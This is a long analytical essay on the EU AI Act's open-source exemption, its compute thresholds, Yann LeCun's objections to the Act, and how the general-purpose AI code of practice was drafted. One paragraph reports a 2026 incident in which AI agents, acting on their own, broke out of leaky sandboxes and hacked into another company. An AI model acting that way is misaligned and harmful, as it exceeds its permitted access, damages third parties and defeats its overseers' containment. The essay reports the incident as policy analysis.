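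LeCun still had some reason to be pleased. A few days after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker wrote in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that he thought only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two other models had passed 10^25 FLOP. The open-weight models that Meta had released by then were therefore very probably below the threshold. Whether they were also open-source under the Act was a separate question, on which the Commission did not give its view until July 2025.

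### What the Commission counts as open

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the four rights in the clause. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying, use it, change it and pass it on. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the provider loses the exemption.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

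- permission for research or other non-commercial use only;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- limits that start when a user's service reaches a certain size, such as a number of monthly active users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A provider may ask users to credit it, or to release modified versions under the same or comparable terms, as many traditional open-source licences do. It may also check who is downloading the model, as long as the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. In Recital 102, the drafters expected research and growth to come from people freely using and redistributing models, so limits that would reduce that benefit are refused, such as reserving some uses for the provider or excluding its largest rivals.

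It is harder to judge whether a licence with safety restrictions qualifies. The Commission accepts terms that keep a model out of uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. This matters for BLOOM, a language model that a collaboration of more than 1,200 researchers built on a French public supercomputer and released under a "responsible AI" licence. Such licences forbid a list of harmful uses. A short list aimed at serious dangers would probably pass, but a long one that also ruled out merely undesirable uses might not. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

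A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. Under Recital 103, charging includes making money from related support or from users' personal data, except in dealings between microenterprises, which in EU law are firms with fewer than ten staff. The Commission also counts offering a model only on the provider's own website, where users pay or see advertisements. It treats a demand for personal data as payment too, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. But a company may publish a model freely and sell optional extras, including a premium version with more features. The drafters gave no reason for this rule in the recital, but the most likely reason is that a company earning money from a model can afford to document it.

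The guidelines also settle two questions that the open-source groups had raised in 2023, though not quite as the groups had hoped. The coordinator of a collaboration usually counts as the provider, so one person or organisation may have duties that a loose group cannot share out. The Parliament's draft had a recital saying that hosting a component on an open repository did not count as placing it on the market, but the Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. A hobbyist might still fall outside the law, because the Act only covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The Commission does not explain when an unpaid volunteer's upload counts as commercial.

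### Three worked examples

**Llama 3.1 405B.** Meta released this model in July 2024, and anyone who accepts its licence can download the weights. The Commission's guidelines contain a formula for estimating the training computation of a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments the model processes in training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching Meta's reported figure. That is 3.8 times the threshold for systemic risk, so the law presumes that the model belongs to the upper tier, where there is no open-source exemption, whatever the licence.

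Meta could argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, which becomes easier to show as a model ages. But the provider has the burden of proof, and it cannot cite safeguards as a reason, because the Commission considers that even a model with good safeguards has risks that someone must keep assessing. If the argument succeeded, whether the model was exempt would depend on its licence.

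The licence would very probably fail. A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for separate permission. This affects only a handful of Meta's largest competitors, and almost everyone else can use Llama commercially for free. But the Commission gives this kind of condition as its third example, and the guidelines make no exception for limits that affect few companies.

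The licence test matters more for Llama's smaller versions. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same series, trained on a similar amount of text, used about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so it is not presumed to pose a systemic risk. If Meta released it under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 instead of the Llama licence, it would no longer have to provide the documentation for the authorities and for downstream companies. The Washington Post named Meta as a likely beneficiary of the exemption in 2023, and Meta could still benefit for models of this size by dropping one clause from the licence.

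An annex to the Commission's guidelines calculates the training computation of eight unnamed models. One, with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the guideline figure of 10^23, so the model would normally count as general-purpose, but it is about a sixtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. If a university spin-off in Canada trained such a model, put it on a public repository under the Apache licence, and published its architecture and instructions for use, it would not need a file for the AI Office, an information pack for customers or a representative in Europe. It would still need a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and a public summary of the training content on the AI Office's template. The spin-off would keep the exemption if it later offered optional paid support, but lose it if people could use the model only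 by buying that support.

The Commission uses the one-third rule as a proxy for whether modifying a model significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training computation is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a start-up fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of medical text, the extra training would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the same formula, or 0.06 percent of the original. The start-up would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the one-third threshold.

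The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the test compares the amounts of text. The Commission set a relative limit for this reason, since people who modify large models would reach a fixed limit sooner than people who train small models on the same data. If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others.

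The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers reach the threshold today. One that did so with Llama 3.1 405B would take on the upper-tier duties for the modified model and would have to notify the Commission. Below the threshold, the start-up is not a model provider, though it is responsible for any product it sells. Computation is a fair guide to how much a model has learned but a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Hacker pointed out that people who download a model can remove its safety layers quite easily, even by accident. A fine-tuner who removes them with a thousandth of the original computation has changed the model's systemic risk, which in principle makes it a provider, but the numerical test indicates that it isn't one.

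### Too narrow or too generous?

Some critics find the exemption too narrow and others too broad. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) finds the Act's open-source exemptions "very limited in scope" and concludes that the law discourages people from contributing to open projects based in Europe. Much of its analysis concerns the separate clause for AI systems, but a similar argument can be made about models, because the exemption removes mostly the work that Stanford's researchers rated cheap and still requires a summary of training data, for which a small group may need a lawyer.

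The final Act dropped the heaviest burdens that EleutherAI described, but the open-source exemption had little to do with that. The Act doesn't require a quality management system or an outside audit for ordinary models, whether open or closed. Many volunteer models also fall outside its definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission moved its guideline figure for that definition to 10^23 FLOP after noticing that the smaller models among its earlier examples came from academic groups and non-profits training purely for research, which it did not think the Act should cover. Falling below that figure helps a small research group more than the exemption does, because it normally removes the copyright and data duties as well.

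Writing for Open Future, Paul Keller objected that the exemption gives companies too much. He pointed out that an open model could now be less well documented than a closed one, and he expected companies to adopt open licences to avoid basic transparency while violating the spirit of those licences. He wanted the negotiators to drop the exemption for models and rely on the tiers. The risk he described has shrunk since the Commission set out its licence test, which excludes models whose licences restrict who may use them. But a company can still publish weights under the Apache licence, keep its test results and most details of its training private, and be exempt from giving them to the AI Office in a technical file.

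This weakens the reasoning in Recital 102, and one of the best arguments against it comes from the open-source side. EleutherAI and its partners wrote that, unlike ordinary software, an AI system cannot be understood from the finished product alone, because its behaviour also depends on the training data and methods. They gave the example of Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. A reporter could trace the problem to particular pictures in the training data only because LAION had published the dataset. The model's weights alone would not have revealed the source. The required training summary helps a little, but a reporter cannot use it to search the dataset.

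The gap also matters for the argument Bengio and his co-signatories made in 2023 that only the provider knows what is inside a model. A company that builds a CV sorter on an exempt open model must still meet its own legal duties, but Article 53 does not entitle it to the information pack that a closed provider would have to supply. It gets the public usage information, which must cover the model's capabilities and limits, and it can freely examine and test the weights. For some purposes this access is more useful than a document, but it does not reveal how the developer trained the model.

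*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal, criticises the negotiators for not considering degrees of openness. Developers can withhold a model, give access through an online service, release it in stages or disclose everything. The exemption gives full relief to models that meet its conditions on licence, weights, architecture and usage information, and none to the rest. A law with several levels of relief could have required more documentation from companies that publish weights but not data. It would also have been harder to apply, and the Commission already needed 21 paragraphs of its guidelines to explain a single threshold.

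Hacker objected on safety grounds. He wrote that open models were "freed from regulation" unless they carried systemic risk. This overstates the exemption, since the copyright and data duties remain, but his main argument does not depend on it. He accepted that open models counteract monopoly, but thought that above a certain capability the danger of misuse outweighs this benefit, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and use it for malware or terrorism. He proposed a ban on full open release that would start well below the Act's threshold, at a suggested 10^23 FLOP or performance equal to GPT-3.5. Models above that level could still be offered through a monitored service. To make up for the loss of openness, independent researchers would get access to closed models too.

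By the Commission's estimates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters now exceeds that computing figure, so the ban would cover nearly every language model that counts as general-purpose, including ones small enough to run on a laptop. The performance test has the same weakness, because small models have kept improving. Hacker himself noted that Mixtral, which Mistral released two days after the deal, rivalled GPT-3.5 despite being much smaller. A workable limit would have to test directly for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with making a weapon, and the Act reserves that kind of testing for the upper tier.

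## What does LeCun object to in European regulation, and does the law do what he says?

LeCun welcomed the open-source exemption in December 2023, but he kept criticising the Act and European attitudes to AI after it passed. He complained that the Act regulates research and development. He said that fear of AI serves companies that want rules against open models, and that a few American and Chinese firms would then control what people read. He also thought that Europe invests too little and is too risk-averse. His complaint about research is only partly right, mainly for the largest models, and most of the evidence from Brussels contradicts his claim about who wanted the rules.

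### Does the Act regulate research?

EU governments gave the Act its final approval in May 2024, while LeCun was in Paris for VivaTech, a technology fair. There he said "the big question" was whether the law should regulate AI research and development at all, according to CNN's *Big Tech execs say Europe's new AI law could harm innovation*. He said some of the Act's clauses did, which he thought was a bad idea, but he did not say which ones.

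Two exclusions in Article 2 seem to contradict LeCun. Article 2(6) exempts any model developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) is broader and exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, in the wording printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the law should respect the freedom of science, and it extends the protection to companies' work on future products.

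A university group that trains a language model, publishes a paper about it and keeps the weights to itself therefore has no duties under the Act. But the exclusion ends when the group releases the model, and open research often involves a release because other scientists need the weights to check and extend the results. A group that uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository normally has the copyright and training-data duties that apply even to open-source models.

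The Act does burden researchers who share their models, but not those who publish only a paper. The burden is light, and most academic models are too small to count as general-purpose. A research-only licence would probably not remove the burden, because a provider would struggle to argue under Article 2(6) that a model capable of many tasks exists solely for research.

### Duties that begin before release

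LeCun's claim is stronger for models above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets a two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, which can start before a model reaches the threshold, when "it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose a company plans to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady pace over 100 days. It will cross the threshold on day 25, but it knew the total when it reserved the chips, so on a plain reading the two weeks may start before training does. The company has to send information, but it does not have to ask permission or wait for an answer.

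Article 55 goes further, because its duty to reduce systemic risks covers a model's development as well as its release. The code of practice, which appeared a year after LeCun's remark, commits its signatories to continue developing a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes this commitment among the duties that apply before a public release. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign accept a rule about development itself.

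These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release. The most likely explanation is that they apply to providers, meaning companies that place a model on the market, and that a company planning a release must deal with the risks it takes beforehand. It remains unclear whether the duties apply when a company uses a powerful model only internally. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

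Recital 97 exempts some models that companies use only internally, but not those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Pistillo concludes that internal use probably brings a model under the Act unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research, though he calls the question open. This matters most when a company uses a model to help build the next one, which it could call scientific research. But under Recital 25, AI systems not developed solely for research remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research, so a model that the company also means to sell would probably not be exempt.

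| What the developer does | Does the Act's chapter on models apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains a small model and publishes only a paper | No |
| Publishes the weights of a general-purpose model under a free licence, below 10^25 FLOP | Normally, but only the copyright policy and training summary |
| Trains a model above 10^25 FLOP that it plans to release | Yes, including notification and risk assessment during development |
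| Uses a model above 10^25 FLOP only inside the company | Disputed |

LeCun was therefore right that some clauses apply to research and development, but wrong to speak as if they covered the whole field. They mainly concern companies that can afford the largest training runs, and they don't restrict what scientists may study or which methods they may use.

He also thought such clauses were premature. He told CNN that working out how to make future superintelligent systems safe was like asking in 1925 how to make jet transport safe, before anyone had invented it. The comparison fits some of the speculation about machines that do not exist, but governments in 1925 did regulate existing aeroplanes. Under a convention signed in Paris in 1919, aircraft on international flights needed a certificate of airworthiness. Article 55 is closer to that requirement, since providers have to test the models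 they are building.

An incident in July 2026 raises a harder problem for his view. OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar cases (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He argued that the agents did what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, careless engineering in one company harmed another, and a law that regulated only finished products might not have applied. He also called such incidents "totally preventable", which may be true but is also a reason to require companies to prevent them.

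### Who wanted the rules?

LeCun has long argued that warnings about AI help large companies shut out competitors. In a 2023 post aimed at Hinton, Bengio and Russell, he wrote that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. By VivaTech in June 2026, his main target was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He said companies like it were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported.

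In the 2023 negotiations OpenAI and Google pushed against the EU's rules. If these companies had captured the rules, one would expect them to have asked for them and to suffer less from them than their rivals. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay of the code of practice in 2025 partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The paper defends the rules, but the lobbying it describes was public. On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 companies that call themselves Europe's "AI Champions" also wrote a letter pressing the EU to "stop the clock".

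The companies LeCun accuses of regulatory capture also have to comply with the law. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI guide 'leaves key questions unresolved'* (2025) cites lawyers at William Fry, who gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama as examples of the models covered. Small open-source developers got an exemption, whereas a captured law would presumably have burdened them.

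LeCun's argument is stronger for the most powerful open models, because the duty to reduce risks is harder to meet for a company that has published its model's weights. A company that offers its model only as an online service can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. Closed companies gain from that difference even if they never lobbied for it. But the difference follows from how open release works, so it would arise even under an honest regulator worried about misuse.

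LeCun's most recent attack, on 22 November 2026, concerned American politics. He accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating the dangers of open models to keep control of the industry, and called this a new form of "medieval obscurantism". He was reacting to a roughly three-year-old video of Amodei warning members of Congress about models with freely available weights. But Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d'Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d'IA* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had written in July 2026 that he did not support a ban on open-weight models and wanted safety checks for the most powerful systems. LeCun could reasonably object that such checks might still stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but "illegal" is the wrong word for that restriction.

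LeCun also explains Amodei's warnings in two ways that don't fit together well. In November he described them as a means of keeping control. In the October interview with Forlini he called Amodei "completely deluded" and said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously. Amodei could sincerely believe in the danger and also profit from warning about it, but then his warnings are not a pretext, and the question is whether he is right. Neither explanation covers Bengio, who has no AI products to protect. In June 2026 LeCun spoke more mildly, saying that he disagreed with "some of my friends" on the issue.

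### LeCun's views and Meta's

Critics can turn the charge of self-interest against LeCun because Meta has a stake in open models, but there is good evidence that he held these views independently. The Decoder pointed out in 2023 that he could have chosen his employer and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. At VivaTech in 2026, he said that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued for it until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun also proposed that Meta lead an international effort to train open models, but later said the idea "didn't quite fly".

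LeCun and Meta drifted apart in 2025. Meta turned to catching up with its rivals in language models and put LeCun's research laboratory to work on its short-term goals, and there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. In November he announced that he would leave at the end of the year. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had announced in July that the company would not sign the code of practice (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). LeCun appears to have made no public statement on the code, either when Meta refused or after he left. His statements about research suggest that he would dislike its safety chapter, but Meta's reasons for refusing should not be read as his.

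His opinions on regulation hardly changed after he left, which supports the view that they were his own. But his targets changed, and in his 2026 speeches he mostly criticised American companies and the American government. He didn't mention the AI Act in his speech at the United Nations in June. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), also benefits if investors and governments believe that language models are a dead end and that Europe needs its own technology.

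### Money and fear of risk

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that Europe had plenty of talent but too little money and was afraid of risk. He cited the first Llama model, which "12 or 13 people" had developed in Paris, as an example of the talent. He also said that lawmakers' fears led to sometimes premature rules on risks "that, in fact, do not exist", and that this killed innovation. He named no particular rule, according to The News International's *Meta guru urges Europe to gamble more on AI*.

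LeCun's argument about money does not depend on his argument about rules. He explained that American retirement funds supply capital that Europe lacks, and repealing the Act would not create such funds. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, seven months after he spoke. Investors may have held back before the duties began, but he gave no example of a company or project that the rules had stopped.

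The Act did not stop LeCun, one of its best-known critics, from founding a large AI company in the EU. This is a small test of his argument. In December 2025, Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) quoted him as saying that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised by generative models", so the startup's kind of work had to happen elsewhere, in Paris. The company, AMI Labs, has its headquarters there and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), from a July conference in Paris, reported that about 40 percent of the company's investors are European and that it has chosen to have no office on the American west coast.

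Little follows from this, because few founders have a Turing Award and the chapter on models may hardly apply to AMI Labs. The company builds "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations develop. Its design, JEPA, turns a video into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, ignoring details that nobody could predict, such as the exact value of each pixel. Such a model does not generate language or turn text into pictures, so it will probably fall outside the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models unless AMI Labs adds these abilities.

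The Act's rules on applications are more relevant to AMI Labs. LeCun wants to sell to power plants, pharmaceutical factories and other industrial customers, and the Act classes safety components used in supplying electricity as high-risk. The company may therefore have to follow the rules on applications, which he accepts, but not those on models, which he opposes.

### American and Chinese control of information

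LeCun's main argument for open models concerns power over information. He made it at length at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026, and Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Since every assistant has biases, he said, it would be dangerous for culture and democracy if they all came from a handful of companies in the United States and China. He argued that people need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press, and that most countries cannot afford to build a leading model, so they need an open one they can adapt.

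LeCun compared limits on access with attempts to restrict the printing press, and said that the danger of criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons was "very widely overstated". The printing comparison suits models that mainly pass on what people have already written, which is how he describes language models. But he said in the same speech that they can "invent new things a little bit" in coding and mathematics. The comparison is weaker for cyberattacks, where coding skill matters, because a printing press can only distribute instructions for breaking into computers.

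His concern about dependence has more support. In June 2026 the American government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. LeCun criticised the decision at VivaTech, although it restricted a company he dislikes. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", he said, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). In July he added that the West no longer had a credible provider of open models and that "they're all Chinese". The block was an American decision and Meta had moved away from open models for its own reasons, so neither development came from European law.

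People can want technological independence without opposing the Act. Alberto Gago, who heads Spain's agency for supervising AI, also spoke at the UN event and argued that societies, not "a few techno bros", should decide their technological future (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*).

Europeans who want open models now have to rely largely on Chinese ones, such as those from the company DeepSeek. The Act does not ban models for being open or Chinese. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found that features of the company's models probably conflicted with both the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and it judged the privacy policy clearly unlawful. The privacy problem mostly concerns users of DeepSeek's online app. A European company that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers need not send its users'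 data to China. Europe can therefore keep such models legally available while it enforces its privacy law against the app.

LeCun's long-term answer is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. Participants would each train a shared model on their own data and computers, and exchange only the model's parameters. Countries could use their books and archives to train the model without handing them over, then adapt the finished model to their own needs. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from several EU countries, Britain, India, Japan and elsewhere, and from chip makers such as NVIDIA. LeCun stressed that anyone could join through a public website without authorisation.

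The Act could cause Tapestry real difficulty. LeCun hopes that the shared model will outperform closed ones. Such a model would very probably exceed the threshold for systemic risk, as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024, and lose the open-source exemption. The project's coordinator, as the likely provider, would have to notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft while partners on several continents exchanged them. It would also have to publish a summary of training data that it had never seen, relying on each partner to describe its own share.

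A loose group of volunteers could hardly do all this, so the Act would push the project towards a formal organisation with staff and a budget. LeCun would see this as the kind of obstacle he has warned about. Bengio's side could reply that a model as capable as the leading closed ones would be just as dangerous, and that someone should be responsible for it. Partners who later adapted the model to a language or a public service would have few duties under this chapter, because fine-tuning rarely reaches the one-third limit.

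## How was the code of practice written, and what was Bengio's part?

Article 55 sets out the duties for models with systemic risk in four short points. The code of practice turns these duties into steps companies can follow, and Bengio was one of the thirteen people who wrote it. He chaired the group on technical measures for reducing systemic risks. The thirteen controlled the code's wording, but they could not decide which companies the duties covered, whether the code was legally adequate or whether anyone signed it.

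### The drafters and the timetable

The AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By then the Office had chosen thirteen experts from the applicants to lead four working groups. It looked for expertise, independence (including having no financial interests at stake) and a balance of countries and genders.

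| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

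Working Group 1 wrote rules for all providers, and the other three groups wrote rules only for providers of models with systemic risk. Bengio therefore had no formal responsibility for the transparency and copyright rules, the only ones in the code that concern smaller developers. Both his vice-chairs had links to his other work. Privitera was the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila. Schaake and Bengio had both signed the open letters of November 2023.

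In each round the chairs published a draft, participants commented on it in online meetings and in writing, and the chairs revised it. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December, with four weeks for comments over Christmas, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025, with less than three weeks. According to the AI Office's closing message, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC put online, the process involved more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses.

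The Office had planned to present the final text in April 2025, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May. The Commission received the text on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The chairs held no further round of public comment in between.

### What a chair could decide

The chairs had to combine the comments into a text and lead the discussions about it, with organisational help and legal advice from the AI Office. They could not go beyond the Act. The December draft, for example, asked companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed. In March the chairs limited this to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, saying that this aligned the code better with the Act.

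They had no say in what happened to the finished code either. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would judge whether it was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it for the whole EU, according to the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The chairs also could not settle how many companies the safety chapter would cover, although this affected almost everything in it. In a joint statement that appeared with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. In December they had warned that a much larger number might force them to rewrite the text, for instance with more tiers.

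The drafts do not show what Bengio himself contributed, because all thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed every draft and no clause is attributed to one person. The November draft has a section on technical risk mitigation, which was his group's subject. Under its measures, a company would match each level of danger to safeguards, write a report on each model's risks, and state in advance when it would stop developing a model, withdraw it or delete it. These measures fit Bengio's view that developers should have to show that their models are safe. But his vice-chairs worked on the same section and hundreds of participants could comment on it, so this does not prove that he wrote any particular measure. The headline of Bertuzzi's MLex article, *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models* (2025), puts him first, although Samwald and Schaake held the same rank.

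### How the drafts changed

The number of commitments in the safety part fell from 19 in the December draft to 16 in March and 10 in the final text, partly because the chairs merged some. In notes to the December and March drafts, the chairs described what they had changed and which objections they were answering, though they usually identified the objectors only as "providers" or "stakeholders". The final text has no notes like these, so the reasons for the last changes are less clear.

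| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess | Outside evaluators before release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing, not defined |
| December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight | Only for risks that may be new, or that the company lacks the expertise to assess |
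| March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; manipulation | For every systemic risk identified, from November 2025, unless a comparable model is already available |
| July 2025 | The same four | For every systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than a comparable one or the company finds no qualified evaluator |

The most disputed change to the list came in March, when the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of other risks that companies might consider. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), written with the campaign group LobbyControl, reported that Google and Microsoft had asked member states for this change in identical wording, and treated the change as a victory for the two companies.

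The chairs said in March that the risks they had dropped were serious, but that other laws and other parts of the Act dealt with them better. They wanted the list to cover only risks specific to the most capable models. This argument has some merit, since a CV sorter built on a weak model can discriminate as badly as one built on a strong model. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights and a model's reach, and one biased model can pass its bias to thousands of products. The Act allowed either choice. The companies' lobbying and the chairs' reading of the law both favoured dropping the risks, so the lobby papers do not show which of them decided the matter.

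Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI), keeps the four compulsory risks. It also commits signatories to look for further systemic risks using a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. This is slightly firmer than the March wording, which offered such risks for "potential consideration".

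In every round, the chairs rewrote the duty to use outside evaluators, and the changes did not always favour the companies. After the November draft, providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators and feared that outside tests would become a licence they needed before each release. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. In December the chairs limited the duty to companies that could not show that their model added no risk to that of models already on the market, or that lacked the expertise to assess the risk themselves.

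In March the chairs made outside assessment a general duty with exceptions. A company could do without outside assessors if its model was at least as safe as one already available, which meant, among other things, that it scored no higher on tests of the relevant capabilities. A company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of its best model could probably use this exception, but one releasing a stronger model could not. The chairs gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors and let them turn down any who would not protect trade secrets.

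The final text keeps the general duty without the grace period. A company that finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead alone, but it must treat the lack of an outside opinion as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could become a loophole, because the company runs the search itself. To narrow it, the text calls for early search efforts, such as a public invitation that stays open for 20 business days.

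A smaller change affected the part that Bengio's group had drafted. In November the chairs wanted companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents objected that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into a model's dangers before staff could begin it. In December the chairs dropped the requirement and asked only for the reasoning behind the release decision. The objection was plausible, but the AI Office could no longer be sure of seeing the same document as the company's managers.

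### Complaints from both directions

The most detailed complaints were about the workshops for model providers, where only the providers could discuss the drafts with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified this on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. About half of the companies on the reported list of invitations were American, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some 350 other organisations took part in large online meetings, where they sent in questions beforehand, voted on them and could not unmute themselves. The Commission had promised all participants minutes of the workshops, but people involved said they never got them. Civil society groups had one workshop, after the March draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without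 Borders left the process.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft in 2024. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants only organised meetings and summarised comments, but that work can still affect what drafters notice. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

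In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had more direct conversation with the people writing the text. Some of this access was justified. Bengio's side had argued in 2023 that providers know things about their models that nobody else knows, and drafters who believed that had to talk to them, but this does not explain why the other participants did not get the minutes of those meetings.

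Industry still objected to the code. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose it. Meta complained loudly and in the end refused to sign. On the day the final text appeared, CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, said the code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers.

Complaints that the drafters leaned towards extreme risks are less well documented. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the drafts overly prescriptive and said that "members of civil society" led the working groups. This description is loose, since many of the thirteen worked at universities. But the safety groups did include several specialists in the dangers of the most advanced models. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Anderljung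 came from GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern such models.

The March draft kept loss of control on the compulsory list and made discrimination optional, which rights groups could cite as evidence of the same leaning. But the same thirteen people had put discrimination on that list in November, and Ziosi had worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate. Their backgrounds may explain why loss of control stayed on the list throughout, but not why discrimination came off it.

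### Why Bengio agreed to write a voluntary code

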